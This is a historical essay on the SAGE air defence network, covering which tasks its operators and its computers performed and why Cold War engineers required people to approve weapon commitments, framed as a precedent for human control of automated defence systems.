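# The SAGE air defence network as a precedent for human control of AI-driven defence systems

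## What SAGE was and why it was built

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE, was the computer network that directed the air defence of North America from 1958 to 1983. It was built to detect and track Soviet bombers and guide fighters and missiles against them. Its main sites were the direction centers, concrete blockhouses in which a very large computer combined reports from many radars while more than a hundred Air Force officers and airmen watched the results on screens. The system was called "semi-automatic" because the computer calculated where each aircraft was and what course would bring a weapon to it, while people judged which aircraft were hostile and which weapons to commit. SAGE is of interest today because, by the late 1950s, it already had people supervising a military machine that handled information faster than they could.

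### Air defence by hand

Before SAGE, people did all of this work, with methods that had changed little since the Second World War. The basic unit was a radar station with two sets, one to search the sky and one to measure height, from which controllers directed fighter pilots towards their targets. *The Computer in the Garbage Can* (Volmar, 2019), a dissertation on the history of American air defence, describes how commanders dispersed squadrons of one or two dozen fighters across the region they had to protect. Judgement was dispersed too, as ground crews and pilots each made routine decisions that could alter the whole battle.

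The radar station at North Truro, on Cape Cod, sent its reports over dedicated telephone lines to a control centre at Otis Air Force Base in Massachusetts. People there copied them by hand onto Plexiglas plotting boards, together with reports from other radars, Navy ships and civilian volunteers who watched the sky. Controllers used the boards to direct the fighters. News of the battle then went by telephone and teletype to the Colorado headquarters of Air Defense Command, the branch of the Air Force that guarded the continental United States. *Searching the Skies* (Winkler, 1997) describes how enlisted men there stood on scaffolds behind the world's largest Plexiglas board and marked the bombers' progress on the back in grease pencil.

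Every copying step took time, and jet aircraft made the delay far more serious. A bomber at 600 miles an hour covers ten miles a minute, so a five-minute-old mark on the board is off by fifty miles. The narrator of an Air Force film, transcribed in the *SAGE Talk Transcript*, warned that in a mass raid the bombers could be "in on us before we could determine their tracks". (A track is the record of one aircraft's position, speed and heading, built up from successive radar returns.) IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central* (1959), a handbook to SAGE's computers, called the old system "completely inadequate".

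The film promoted SAGE and IBM sold the computers, so neither was a neutral source. But Air Defense Command had already responded to a false alarm. On 16 April 1952, after reports from Alaska and Maine of unidentified aircraft, its headquarters issued an alert that sent hundreds of pilots running to their planes. Winkler writes that the episode forced planners to admit how poorly they could evaluate a threat, and that telephone and teletype were too slow to keep a commander informed as a battle developed.

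The manual system was slow, but nobody had reason to fear that a machine would act faster than its supervisors could follow, because information moved from one stage to the next only when a person passed it on.

### From the Soviet bomb to the first direction center

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, about three years earlier than American intelligence expected. It also had aircraft that could reach the United States over the Arctic, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later developed SAGE.

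Atomic weapons raised the standard for air defence. In the Second World War, defenders could succeed by attrition. *The Birth of SAGE 1951-1958*, McMullen's official history for Air Defense Command, reports the American general Carl Spaatz's view that if his bomber formations consistently lost four per cent of their planes, morale would fall so low that the air war would have to stop. German losses in the Battle of Britain were six to eight per cent. Shooting down that share of attackers gives little protection against atomic bombs, because a single aircraft that gets through can devastate a city.

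McMullen records claims that the radar network the Air Force was building at the end of 1950 would stop, at most, 5 to 30 per cent of the bombers in a raid. Winkler attributes a best-case estimate of 30 per cent to the Air Force and one of about 10 per cent to a committee of scientists led by George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Even at 30 per cent, seven in ten bombers would reach their targets. These estimates were projections from wartime experience and peacetime exercises, and their wide range shows how uncertain they were.

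Valley had visited a radar station after the Soviet test and found equipment left over from the war and operators with hardly any training in air defence. His committee, which met weekly from January 1950, concluded that the worst weakness was that ground radar cannot detect aircraft below the horizon. A bomber crew could pick up a station's signals before the station detected the aircraft, then descend and pass beneath the beam. Flying low burns more fuel, but the committee calculated that a bomber would need to do so for only about a tenth of the journey.

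The remedy was to place many radars close together, but their reports then had to be merged while the aircraft were still in the air. The committee proposed sending the radar data automatically to a central computer that would process them as they arrived. When Valley telephoned computer manufacturers to ask for such a machine, they dismissed him as a crackpot. He then found Whirlwind on his own campus, a computer that a group under the engineer Jay Forrester had begun as part of a flight simulator for the Navy. It was fast enough, and its sponsor was about to abandon it. In September 1950, a radar at Hanscom Field, outside Boston, picked up a passing aircraft and sent the signal over a telephone line to Whirlwind, which displayed the result on its screen.

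A study group of 28 scientists, Project Charles, endorsed the plan in 1951, although its director warned the Air Force against expecting any single invention to solve the problem. MIT set up Lincoln Laboratory to do the work. The government argued over the cost and merits of automated air defence until August 1953. According to McMullen, news of a Soviet thermonuclear test that month ended the opposition within the Eisenhower administration.

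By then the laboratory had nearly finished a working model on and around Cape Cod. The Cape Cod System could follow 48 aircraft and control ten interceptions at once. Its trials began in October 1953. Forrester's group had just fitted Whirlwind with a new kind of memory made of magnetic cores, which ran for two weeks, whereas the old memory had failed every two hours on average. In one experiment Whirlwind sent steering commands directly to the autopilot of a B-26, and the pilot, after sighting the target, let the autopilot complete the interception. A larger prototype followed at Lexington, Massachusetts, in 1955. The first operational direction center opened at McGuire Air Force Base in New Jersey in 1958, on 1 July by the laboratory's account and in June by Winkler's.

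### How the parts fitted together

Each direction center was responsible for one sector, a region much larger than the area a single radar station had covered. *Sage*, a paper by system developers Everett, Zraket and Bennington that SAGE sites handed to visitors, describes the Boston sector as typical. That sector ran from Maine to Connecticut and from New York to hundreds of miles out to sea.

Long-range radars covered the sector, and smaller "gap-filler" radars between them detected low-flying aircraft. Ships, radar aircraft and platforms standing in the Atlantic extended the coverage beyond the coast, and a chain of stations across the Arctic, the Distant Early Warning Line, would give the first warning of an attack. Radars on land sent their returns over telephone circuits at 1,300 digital pulses a second. Flight plans came by teletype. Where automatic transmission was too expensive or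 impossible, people passed information by voice and others entered it on punched cards or keyboards.

The computer converted all of this to a single map, calculated the tracks and displayed them at the operators' consoles. Once the crew had committed a fighter or a missile, the computer worked out a course to the target and kept sending corrections as the target moved. Fighter crews reported the result, so the center's crew could tell whether the engagement had succeeded or needed a second attempt. An engagement here means the use of a weapon against one target, from the decision to attack to the outcome. When an aircraft left the sector, the computer automatically passed its track to the neighbouring direction center. A smaller number of combat centers ranked above the direction centers, and each allocated weapons among several sectors. Their computers, a variant designated AN/FSQ-8, exchanged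 data with the direction centers and higher headquarters but took in no radar data themselves.

The direction center's computer was the AN/FSQ-7, which IBM built from the Whirlwind design and which filled a whole floor. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives its weight as 250 tons and its power supply as 3,000 kilowatts. The laboratory counts 49,000 vacuum tubes, the glass valves that did the work of later transistors, while Everett and colleagues put the number at almost 60,000. The AN/FSQ-7 consisted of two identical computers. One ran the air defence while the other stood by or underwent maintenance. Several times a minute, the active machine copied changes in the air picture to the other, so that the second could take over within seconds. Both were down together for less than four hours a year on average. The designers duplicated the computer because a failure would have left the people in the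 building with little to work from and, according to Everett and colleagues, the sector without air defence.

The same paper reports that a direction center could receive more than 10,000 bits of data in one second, and that the computer generated about two hundred different displays every two and a half seconds, with up to 20,000 characters among them. No crew could read all of that, so each console showed a selection suited to its operator's job, and the operator could ask for more.

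Winkler counts 142 main radar stations and 96 gap-filler radars supplying data to the network at its peak in 1962. Its weapons were 800 interceptor aircraft in 41 squadrons, seven squadrons of the Air Force's BOMARC anti-aircraft missile, and scores of Army battalions with the Nike missile.

### Size, cost and early decline

The Air Force built about half the SAGE direction centers it had planned. Its schedule of December 1955 called for 46, at a cost of $1.161 billion. Volmar counts 22 installations, one of them in Canada. All were direction centers, and three had a combat center alongside. MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives 24 direction centers and 3 combat centers, as does *The SAGE Story*, a short history by MITRE, the company that took over the engineering of SAGE from the laboratory. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* gives 23 sites. Winkler agrees with Volmar on 22 direction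 centers but lists eight combat centers.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from counting different things. IBM made 24 AN/FSQ-7s and 3 AN/FSQ-8s, which matches the laboratory's totals, but one AN/FSQ-7 was in Santa Monica, California, where a contractor used it to develop and test software. The plans of 1956 and 1957 included eight combat centers. Volmar's count is the most useful because it also covers unusual cases, such as a combat center in North Dakota that received a building but never any equipment.

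Estimates of the cost also vary. Winkler puts development and deployment at $8 billion over the first ten years, while Volmar gives about $11 billion for the whole project and reports that by 1962 it was costing $2 billion a year. Either figure is several times what the Air Force had budgeted in 1955, and MITRE says SAGE cost more than the Manhattan Project.

By the time the money was spent, the threat had changed. The Soviet Union launched an intercontinental ballistic missile in August 1957 and put Sputnik into orbit that October. SAGE could do nothing against a missile in flight. Its blockhouses could withstand a blast of only five pounds per square inch above normal air pressure, so, as Winkler notes, a missile strike could have wrecked the network long before the first bombers crossed the Arctic Circle. The Air Force planned to put new control centers deep underground but suspended the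 programme in late 1959, when digging was under way only at North Bay, Ontario. It later added small backup command posts at radar stations to take over if missiles destroyed the local direction center. The Soviet Union had put its money into missiles and never built the large bomber fleet that SAGE was meant to counter. Volmar calls the network "doubly irrelevant" because it was easy to destroy and had few targets.

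That judgement is a little too sweeping, since some Soviet bombers remained and somebody had to watch for them. But the American government largely acted on it. By the time North Bay opened in 1963 and completed the network, five other sites had already closed, each after four years of service or less. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told Congress in 1966 that without a defence against missiles, bomber defences "would contribute very little" to limiting the damage of a Soviet attack. Twelve more sites closed between 1966 and 1969. Six kept working until 1983, still using vacuum-tube computers.

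The mass raid that SAGE crews trained for never came, so the evidence on how well they supervised the machine comes from trials, exercises and routine peacetime work.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually classify automated weapons by the role a person plays in the "loop" of detecting a target, deciding whether to attack, and attacking. Suppose a computer is tracking an unidentified aircraft and has a missile ready. With a human in the loop, the computer can't fire until a person approves the attack. With a human on the loop, the computer attacks unless a person stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop an attack once the computer is switched on.

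These terms specify who can say yes or no, but not whether that person has time to examine the case or any information besides the machine's own display to check it against. An officer who approves an attack within two seconds because a symbol on a screen is marked hostile is in the loop by definition, but the approval may be a very weak check on the machine. In SAGE, more than a hundred people at a time worked with a computer whose full output none of them could read. The system therefore raises the question of whether supervision remains real when a machine works faster than people can review what it does.

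## What the operators did and what the computer did

Air Force programmers explained in *SAGE Programming Agency* (1971) that parts of the software ran "automatically or semi-automatically", depending on how the crew had set their switches. The computer always calculated courses and people always committed weapons, but the computer did the many tasks in between by itself unless somebody stepped in.

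Following one aircraft through a direction center shows which tasks the operators did and which the computer did. Suppose an unidentified jet is approaching the New England coast at 600 miles an hour.

### The console

Most of the crew worked on the fourth floor, in separate rooms for air surveillance, identification, weapons control and other jobs, with up to fifty people in a room. Each operator had a console with a round 19-inch screen, the situation display, which showed aircraft moving across a map of the sector. Everett and colleagues report that a new picture appeared every two and a half seconds, so a jet would move a little under half a mile between pictures. A much smaller screen showed text, such as the weather at several air bases.

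Casteel, an Air Force captain who ran a maintenance crew at the direction center in Adair, Oregon, explains in *Recollections of the SAGE System* how each console showed only part of the data. The computer sent all the map data to every console at once, and the console's circuits blocked whatever the operator had not selected. One operator might choose certain categories of track, while another added sector boundaries or predicted interception points. Some items were always on the screen, and the computer could add a high-priority display without a request. Radar returns were optional. Thelen's *IBM SAGE*, a web page of veterans' notes, quotes Les Earnest, the engineer who designed the layout of the console for directing interceptions, as writing that this console usually didn't display them.

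To pick out an aircraft, the operator aimed a light gun, a hand-held sensor with a trigger, at the screen. The display drew its items one after another, so the system could identify the selected item by timing, without measuring where the gun was pointing. When the operator pulled the trigger, the circuits waited for the next bright spot to light up in front of the sensor, then copied the data, including coordinates, for whatever the display was drawing at that instant. Only the newest radar returns and the dots that marked tracks were bright enough to register. The gun also projected a small circle of light onto the glass, but only to help the operator aim.

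The operator set switches on the console to specify an action, such as starting a track or assigning a fighter, then fired the light gun to identify the aircraft. Everett and colleagues write that the computer read the keyboards every several seconds, so a command might wait briefly before the program registered it. After that, a requested display or a new steering order for a weapon took only several seconds, but other changes could take several minutes to work through the whole system.

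The program also checked what people entered, and when it rejected an operator's action, the small screen could show the reason. Everett and colleagues mention this in passing and don't list the grounds for rejection. Although operators could override some of what the program did, these checks meant that it could also reject some of their actions.

### From radar echo to track

A jet first came within range of a long-range radar whose antenna turned five times a minute, so the beam crossed the jet every twelve seconds. At the radar station, a machine called the AN/FST-2 converted the echoes into digital messages giving the aircraft's range and bearing and sent them to the direction center, with no action needed from an operator. As Casteel describes it, the machine divided the radar's range of about 250 miles into quarter-mile blocks. While the beam passed over an aircraft, successive pulses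 came back from the same block. The AN/FST-2 compared seven to nine pulses at a time to find where this run began and ended, and took the middle as the aircraft's bearing.

Hills and rough seas also return echoes, and a person decided which of these reached the computer. The operator used a "mapper", a radar screen with a light-sensitive cell mounted above it. Only the flashes that the cell detected were passed to the computer. IBM's handbook describes the version for gap-filler radars, in which each return appeared as a blue flash followed by a lingering yellow glow. The cell responded only to blue, so the operator covered patches of useless echoes with a liquid that blocked blue light. The yellow glow still showed through, so the operator could watch that part of the sky even though the computer received nothing from it. Casteel recalls that people at the long-range radars used an amber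 marker and wiped the screen with alcohol to change the pattern.

If an operator painted over nothing, all the clutter reached the computer, but painting over too much could hide a real aircraft from it unless another radar also covered the area. With the older radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon, much of the central area was always painted over. Its replacement rejected stationary objects so much better that the operators needed to paint over very little.

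The surviving returns went to the direction center. Casteel gives a maximum of 16 radars, each reporting up to 500 points per turn of the antenna, or 40,000 returns a minute in total. The computer processed them in frames of about fifteen seconds, each divided into three subframes of about five seconds.

The computer then had to work out which returns came from the same aircraft. *Automatic Tracking System Transfer Function* (Bleier and Vassalotti, 1957), a memorandum written at Lincoln Laboratory the year before the first center opened, describes the procedure. When two new returns were a plausible distance apart, the program joined them into a tentative track. If later returns fit the track, the program made it "established"; otherwise, it deleted it. The program also deleted any tentative track within two miles of an established one, presumably so that a single aircraft would not appear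 twice.

People could start tracks too. The memorandum provides for five track initiators, whose supervisor used an area discriminator to mark the parts of the map where the computer would start tracks. The initiators started tracks everywhere else. On a surveillance screen, the jet would appear as a trail of dots from the last seven sweeps of the radar, with the newest dot the brightest. At 600 miles an hour, that trail is about twelve miles long and covers a little over a minute of flight. To start a track, the initiator set the switches and fired the light gun at the newest dot.

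Starting tracks is probably the clearest example of how the "semi" in "semi-automatic" could be adjusted. The computer started tracks on one part of the map and operators started them on another, and a supervisor set the boundary. An alarm came on if new returns exceeded a set limit for three frames in a row, about 45 seconds, which may have prompted the supervisor to return some areas to manual. Casteel, whose job was maintenance, remembers only operators starting tracks, so centers may in practice have relied on people more than the memorandum suggests.

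If all five initiators looked away, the jet would still get a track in an automatic area, but in a manual area it would remain a trail of dots with no track number. The identification section would then have nothing to work on.

### Keeping the track

Once the jet had an established track, the computer normally followed it without help. The program used the jet's last position and speed to predict where the next return should appear, then searched a small area around that point. A return inside the area meant the jet was flying roughly straight, and the program corrected its estimate, usually within one subframe. If the small area was empty, the program searched a larger one in case the jet had turned. It waited a whole frame before treating the jet as having turned, because a single stray return could otherwise have sent the track in the wrong direction.

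When the returns were too poor or too confusing for this to work, the program referred the track to a track monitor, an operator who could examine the returns and correct the track by hand. If the monitor did nothing and the returns kept failing to fit, the program marked the track "lost", stopped trying to match it with radar returns, and moved it ahead at its last known speed and heading. The jet's symbol could continue across the screen for a time without new radar data.

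The computer also had a fixed number of channels for tracks, and its own fighters needed them too. According to Bleier and Vassalotti's memorandum, if every channel was full when a fighter took off, the program made room by deleting tentative tracks or marking others for removal, including those of friendly and unidentified aircraft. Marking a track set off an alarm, and the track disappeared three subframes later, so an operator had about fifteen seconds to notice that the program was about to drop an unidentified aircraft. The program was therefore making a choice of some tactical importance when its supervisors would have been busiest. The memorandum describes software still in preparation, however, and later versions may have handled overload differently.

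### Height and identity

The search radar gave a jet's position on a map but not its height. To find the height, the computer turned a separate height-finding radar to the jet's bearing. An operator at the radar station then saw the jet as a vertical trace on a screen, moved a horizontal cursor to the middle of it and pressed a button to send the height to the direction center. If the operator didn't respond, the track had no current height, and a controller might send a fighter to the right place at the wrong altitude. The program recorded the age of each track's height.

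Casteel believes this step gave SAGE the "semi-automatic" in its name. Ron Sauro, another veteran whom Thelen quotes, agrees, and adds that the name had nothing to do with people making decisions. This explanation is probably too narrow. A history of naval computing on the same web page shows that the US Navy was already using "semi-automatic" in 1951 for a shipboard fighter-control system. Everett and colleagues also described a much larger role for the crew than measuring height. They wrote that operators were needed above all for "tactical judgments", and their first example was identifying aircraft.

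IBM's handbook lists three ways to identify an aircraft. Many aircraft carried a Mark X transponder, a radio device that identified them automatically by answering a radar signal with a code. Crews approaching the coast had to fly along set corridors and give prearranged check words or perform check manoeuvres. Finally, the computer continuously compared tracks with the flight plans that civil and military crews had filed. It counted how often an aircraft strayed from its planned course and notified the staff each time.

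As soon as a track was established, the program tried to label it "friendly", and labelled it "pending" if it could not. An aircraft could therefore pass as friendly without anyone examining it. The display had a special marking for "suspicious friendlies", but this check worked only if an operator noticed the marking and acted on it.

The jet in this example sends no transponder code and matches no flight plan, so it stays pending. Operators in the identification section then compare its position and heading with the flight plans. In Casteel's account, they could clear it as friendly or declare it unidentified, in which case a fighter pilot might be sent to look at it. Someone might declare it hostile only "at some point" after that. In the Air Force's promotional film, operators decide from their screens that the tracks are hostile, without a visual check. But the film depicts a surprise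 attack, whereas Casteel was describing ordinary practice.

If the identification staff did nothing, nobody would declare the jet hostile, and it would continue towards the coast at ten miles a minute. The automatic labels erred on the side of not attacking. This protected an airliner with a missing flight plan, but in a real raid it would have let bombers get closer while the staff hesitated.

### Committing a weapon

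A lecture by Earnest, Wong and Edwards (1998), *Vigilance and Vacuum Tubes*, includes the transcript of a film in which an alarm sounds in the weapons room when an aircraft turns out to be hostile. A senior director and a senior weapons director study the threat on their screens and assign the track to a weapons director, who decides to send fighters and gives control of them to an intercept director. On the intercept director's screen, an "I" marks an interceptor, a "G" means that tracking is good, and two digits identify the weapons director and the intercept director responsible. A short line shows the fighters' heading, and a code such as RL-15 identifies the flight.

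The computer supplied much of the information for the choice. It kept a record of which weapons the bases had ready and how many the crew had already committed, and it could show possible courses of action and predicted interception points. A person still had to commit the weapon, and separate rules governed permission to fire it. If the directors did nothing, the computer went on tracking the jet and no fighter took off. The 1957 program, though, counted unassigned tracks in a class labelled "HUK", apparently those that might need a weapon, and set off an alarm when there were too many.

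The layout of the weapons room followed this chain of command. Gary Odle, a weapons controller at the direction center in Duluth, Minnesota, described it in *Serving on a SAGE Combat Crew* (2021). Twenty consoles stood around the walls, five for each of four teams. Each team's weapons director had a separate console further in, which faced away from the team's consoles so that the director sat close to the team. The senior director sat on a raised platform in the middle. Three teams each defended a third of the region, while the fourth monitored the whole region for safety.

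Much of a weapons director's work had little to do with the computer. In one night exercise, Odle commanded the team that defended the central third. He kept a third of his fighters in the battle, a third flying to or from it, and a third on the ground to refuel and rearm. As fighters arrived, he assigned each one a target and told the controllers. Then a thunderstorm over the fighters' base made it hard for them to land or take off. The computer could calculate a course to any bomber on the screen, but Odle had to worry about whether he would have a fighter to send.

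### Steering the fighter

At first, controllers radioed a heading, speed and altitude to the fighter pilot, who followed them. SAGE automated the sending of these orders with a data link. The computer sent them as digital messages over telephone lines to ground radio transmitters, which relayed them to the fighter. In the lecture by Earnest and colleagues, Earnest recalls that the orders appeared on a small cockpit display. By Odle's time, pilots could connect the orders directly to the autopilot.

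The link did not work at first because its specification gave the number of bits for each part of a message but not the order in which to send them. One contractor built a transmitter that sent each number starting from one end, and another built a receiver that expected it to start from the other. One of the companies had to redesign its equipment.

Odle's detailed account of a practice interception at Duluth shows what people still had to do once the computer was steering. Two people worked at each controller's console. The controller watched the screen and made the decisions, while a technician operated a large panel of switches beside it.

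When a fighter entered the training area, Odle told the pilot to "follow dolly", which meant connecting the aircraft's flight controls to the data link. He then placed the fighter and its target about 25 miles apart, with the target 5,000 feet higher. As the target turned onto its final heading, he called the settings to the technician, "paired cutoff, angels thirty, Mach point nine three". The fighter was to cut across the target's path at 30,000 feet and 93 per cent of the speed of sound. The technician pressed the buttons and said "Set". Odle aimed the light gun at the target and pulled the trigger.

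That action paired the fighter with the target. From then on, the computer calculated the course and transmitted it to the fighter. Odle told the pilot over the radio which tactic he had chosen, whether to attack again from behind, and which way to turn afterwards. When the pilot found an aircraft on the fighter's own radar, he reported its bearing and range, and Odle confirmed that it was the target. Once the pilot had enough information to ignore the data link, he said "Judy". He was now flying the interception himself and was responsible for keeping the two aircraft apart.

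If the pilot hadn't said "Judy" by the time the two aircraft were six miles apart, Odle ordered him to break away and attack from behind. Two aircraft meeting head-on at 600 miles an hour each close at twenty miles a minute, so they would cover the nineteen miles between the pairing and the six-mile limit in just under a minute. A cutoff attack came in at an angle and took somewhat longer, but the pilot still had only about a minute to find the target, report it, hear the answer and take over.

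The computer controlled the fighter's course for most of that minute, but two people were watching closely. The pilot had a separate radar on the fighter and could take over with one word. Odle watched the same approach on his screen and was to stop it at a fixed distance. If neither acted, the fighter would keep following the computer's course but would not fire, because IBM's handbook left the final part of the interception to the fighter and its crew.

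The data link made it easier for one controller to handle several fighters, and it was harder for Soviet crews to overhear or jam than voice radio. Even so, each controller had to complete a certain number of interceptions a month by voice alone. Odle later served in Alaska, where there was no SAGE computer and controllers always worked by voice.

After the attack, the computer helped guide the fighters back to base.

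### Steering the BOMARC missile

If the weapons director chose a BOMARC missile for the jet, there was no pilot to take over. BOMARC took off vertically under rocket power, then switched to a ramjet, an engine that burns fuel in air compressed by the missile's own speed, and levelled off at high altitude. The computer steered it towards the target and signalled when to start searching with its own downward-pointing radar. When the missile found a bomber, it dived at it. Earnest, who helped to bring BOMARC under SAGE's control, said this was how it was meant to work in theory.

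In the IBM television advertisement *IBM Computers, 1960s*, the officer in charge "makes the final decision", someone shouts "Fire!", and the computer sends the missile its instructions at launch. The computer then adjusts the missile's course automatically whenever the target changes direction. The advertisement presents the launch as one of many successful tests, and IBM had every reason to make the system look infallible, but it shows the same sequence and division of labour as Earnest's account.

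Committing a fighter and attacking with it were separate decisions, and the pilot could still look at the target in between. The launch order for a BOMARC missile covered both decisions. If nobody on the ground did anything more, the computer would keep steering the missile, and the missile would search and dive by itself.

A mistake during maintenance could once have launched BOMARC missiles that nobody had decided to use. To test the missiles' electronics, the crew turned a switch to "Test" and sent simulated firing commands. One of Earnest's colleagues discovered that if someone then turned the switch back to "Operate" without resetting each missile individually, all of them would rise on their launchers and fire. Boeing, which made the missiles, quickly fixed the fault.

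The table sorts the main steps by who had to act.

| Who acted | Step | If nobody intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Turning radar echoes into positions on the map | The computer carried on |
| Machine | Making room when the track channels were full | Some tracks disappeared, after an alarm if they were already established |
| Machine | Calculating a weapon's course | The computer kept updating it |
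| Machine | BOMARC's final search and dive | The missile attacked |
| Person | Painting out clutter | False returns reached the computer |
| Person | Starting tracks in manual areas | The aircraft remained a trail of dots |
| Person | Measuring height | The track had no current height |
| Person | Declaring an aircraft hostile | It stayed pending or unidentified |
| Person | Committing a fighter or missile | No weapon left the ground |
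| Person | Firing a fighter's weapons | The fighter did not attack |
| Machine, unless a person intervened | Starting tracks in automatic areas | The aircraft got a track |
| Machine, unless a person intervened | Following an established track | The track continued, on prediction alone if the returns stopped fitting |
| Machine, unless a person intervened | Labelling an aircraft friendly | It passed as friendly |
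| Machine, unless a person intervened | Steering a fighter by data link | The fighter kept following the computer's course |

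## Why people were kept in the system

In SAGE, no weapon left the ground until a person committed it. Engineers might leave a step like that to a person because the machine cannot yet do it well enough, or because they believe a person ought to decide, however good the machine is. The test is whether an officer should still make the decision if the computer could make it as well as the best officer in the building. If not, the officer was there only because the machine was not good enough.

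The difference between the two reasons hardly matters while the machine performs poorly, because both justify keeping the same person at the same console, but it starts to matter when the machine improves.

### Two explanations from the time

Everett and colleagues wrote in 1957 that many tasks were still "better performed by the man". Operators could pass on the computer's results by telephone or radio. They could recognise certain patterns faster and more meaningfully than "any of our present computers". The most important of these tasks was tactical judgement, including the decision to commit weapons.

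People were plainly needed for the telephone calls and the patterns because the computer could not handle them, though by writing "present", Everett and colleagues conceded that computers might catch up. It is less clear whether tactical judgement was also beyond the computer, because they wrote that it required operators but did not explain why. Perhaps no program in 1957 could decide whether to send scarce fighters after a doubtful aircraft, or perhaps the Air Force would not have let a program decide even if one could.

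Three years later Licklider (1960), a psychologist who had worked on the human side of SAGE at MIT, gave a less flattering explanation in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*. He argued for a closer partnership in which people and computers would think through problems together, and contrasted this with large control systems in which machines had replaced many of the people. Those who remained were "there more to help than to be helped", and mainly did whatever had proved infeasible to automate. He called these systems "semi-automatic" and wrote that they had started out to be fully automatic "but fell short of the goal".

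Licklider was describing a class of systems and did not name SAGE in that passage. He very probably had it in mind, since SAGE was the best-known system of the kind and had "semi-automatic" in its name. But he limited the remark to "some instances" and gave no history of any particular project. Later in the paper he mentioned SAGE approvingly, as a system whose computers suggested courses of action. If a suggestion agreed with a person's own intuition, nobody could neatly separate the computer's contribution from the person's. His remark is therefore good evidence of how a well-informed psychologist saw such jobs in 1960, but weak evidence of what SAGE's designers set out to build.

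### Did anyone ask for a system without operators?

McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE* follows the debate over automation from 1951 to 1953 and records no Air Force requirement for a system without operators, which one would expect to find if SAGE had started out to be fully automatic. The closest thing to such a requirement came from about thirty scientists, known as the Summer Study Group, who met in the summer of 1952 to discuss what Lincoln Laboratory had learned so far. They recommended, among other things, "fully automatic communications" for controlling air defence. Automatic communications would replace the people who passed messages along, but not necessarily those who decided what to do about them.

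Some of the scientists thought that little deciding went on in a control center. The report of Project Charles, the 1951 study that endorsed the computer plan, described a center as an organisation for processing "a large amount of simple information" and using it "to make routine decisions" (quoted in Volmar). If the decisions are routine, there is little reason not to let a computer make them.

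### The rival from Michigan

The engineers had to be more specific when the University of Michigan, working with the Air Force's development center at Rome, New York, proposed a competing design. It would adapt the Comprehensive Display System, which the British had developed for the Royal Navy. In the British system, an operator at a radar screen marked an aircraft with a joystick or trackball, and an electronic store held its position as a pair of voltages. The equipment then moved the mark along automatically. If the aircraft turned sharply or was lost in radar clutter, the operator had to mark it again. Experiments suggested that one operator could track about ten aircraft.

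Michigan's version became known as the Air Defense Integrated System, or ADIS. Each direction center would store up to 100 of its own tracks in digital form and send them automatically to a control center above it. Michigan's engineers did not include a general-purpose computer because they thought one too expensive and unreliable for a system that had to work by 1955. They designed the system so that better equipment could replace the manual parts later.

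Forrester (1952), in *Limited Memorandum L-65*, estimated that ADIS would need roughly 1,200 new operators and maintenance staff in each air division, the regional unit of air defence, against 250 for his own MIT system. This was a competitor's estimate, but Volmar also thinks ADIS would almost certainly have taken more people to run. He finds little support in Michigan's proposal for the idea that the extra operators were there to use judgement, for instance by declining to enter an unimportant aircraft when the system was full. He therefore thinks they were probably an engineering compromise. Even ADIS, then, seems to have kept people because the machines were not ready.

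General Benjamin Chidlaw, the head of Air Defense Command, preferred ADIS to the MIT approach. According to McMullen, his only objection to the Summer Study Group was that its highly automated control system lay too far in the future. In October 1952 he recommended redirecting that system towards defence against ballistic missiles and using ADIS for the "here and now". This suggests that he was not defending human judgement against automation, since a missile leaves people even less time to decide than a bomber does. Volmar adds that the officers knew and trusted the Michigan project, which had come to them through normal channels, and had little idea what MIT was doing.

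### Forrester's argument about rules

Forrester wrote his memorandum for Air Force headquarters on 13 October 1952, the date of Chidlaw's letter recommending ADIS. He spent most of the memorandum attacking Michigan's schedule, which he thought allowed about half the time the work would take. But he also asked what the people in ADIS were supposed to do.

Michigan's supporters had promised that human operators would make the decisions. The operators would have exactly the data they needed and would work "rapidly and efficiently" by following standard operating procedures. Forrester asked what was left to decide if a procedure already supplied the answer. He quoted the minutes of an Air Force conference on tests of the senior director's job, in which one person had to assign three types of weapon against simulated raids of up to 250 planes. The director could not keep up, even with relatively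 few decisions to make. A simple rule for assigning weapons could do as well as human ingenuity, though its results would not be the best possible. To Forrester this seemed to mean that a man could do the job if it were made so simple "that a machine could do it anyhow". He added that Lincoln Laboratory was not certain the findings were valid.

This difficulty applies to any fast system that keeps people in it, not only to ADIS. If operators follow a fixed rule, a machine can follow it faster. If they do something else, the designer has to explain what it is and how they will find time for it. Forrester pointed out that the identification officer in ADIS would have three radar screens, another tube for reading codes and at least 18 knobs and switches, and he doubted that one man could work them all. Michigan also boasted that every operator could call up whatever information he wanted, and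 Forrester asked how an operator would know when to ask for it. The question was fair, but, as Volmar observes, Forrester did not ask it of his own design, SAGE, even though its operators could also call up extra displays.

Forrester also did not think that people's existing jobs were much of a guide. Air Defense Command had developed its procedures by trial and error over ten years, without any machines for handling information. He wrote that building complicated equipment to carry out exactly the same procedures was like using the internal combustion engine to make mechanical horses.

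### From override to approval

Forrester attached a table comparing the systems function by function. In the MIT design, the computer would track aircraft, and operators could start tracks themselves, leave it to the computer or share the work, much as they later could in SAGE. The table lists the assignment of squadrons to raids and of single weapons to single targets as "Automatic with manual override". That would have left a human on the loop, whereas the finished system put one in the loop.

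Licklider's description fits this function well, since the engineers planned to automate it and only partly succeeded, but it does not fit all of SAGE. In the same table, the operator chooses whether a fighter attacks from behind, from the side or head-on, and people monitor the fighters' return to base. MIT's engineers did not propose removing everyone from the system, even in a document meant to show how much more the computer could do.

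By January 1953 the engineers had changed their wording. In the formal proposal that Forrester, George Valley and four colleagues prepared in reply to Michigan, the computer would only recommend a weapon, and people would "monitor and approve" any machine decision that affected the safety of men and aircraft. The machine would already have made these decisions, so the engineers can't have required approval because it was unable to make them. They may still have feared that it would make them badly. But they chose which decisions needed approval by their effect on safety, not their difficulty, and this is the clearest sign in the early record that they thought some decisions belonged to people.

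The proposal was also meant to sell the system. According to Volmar, the engineers presented it as a "transition" that would leave familiar duties in place, and promised that it would redistribute manpower without reducing it. He suggests that they may have wanted to reassure commanders, who guarded their allocation of troops almost as fiercely as their budgets. A promise that officers would approve the computer's decisions would have helped sell the system whether or not the engineers believed in the principle.

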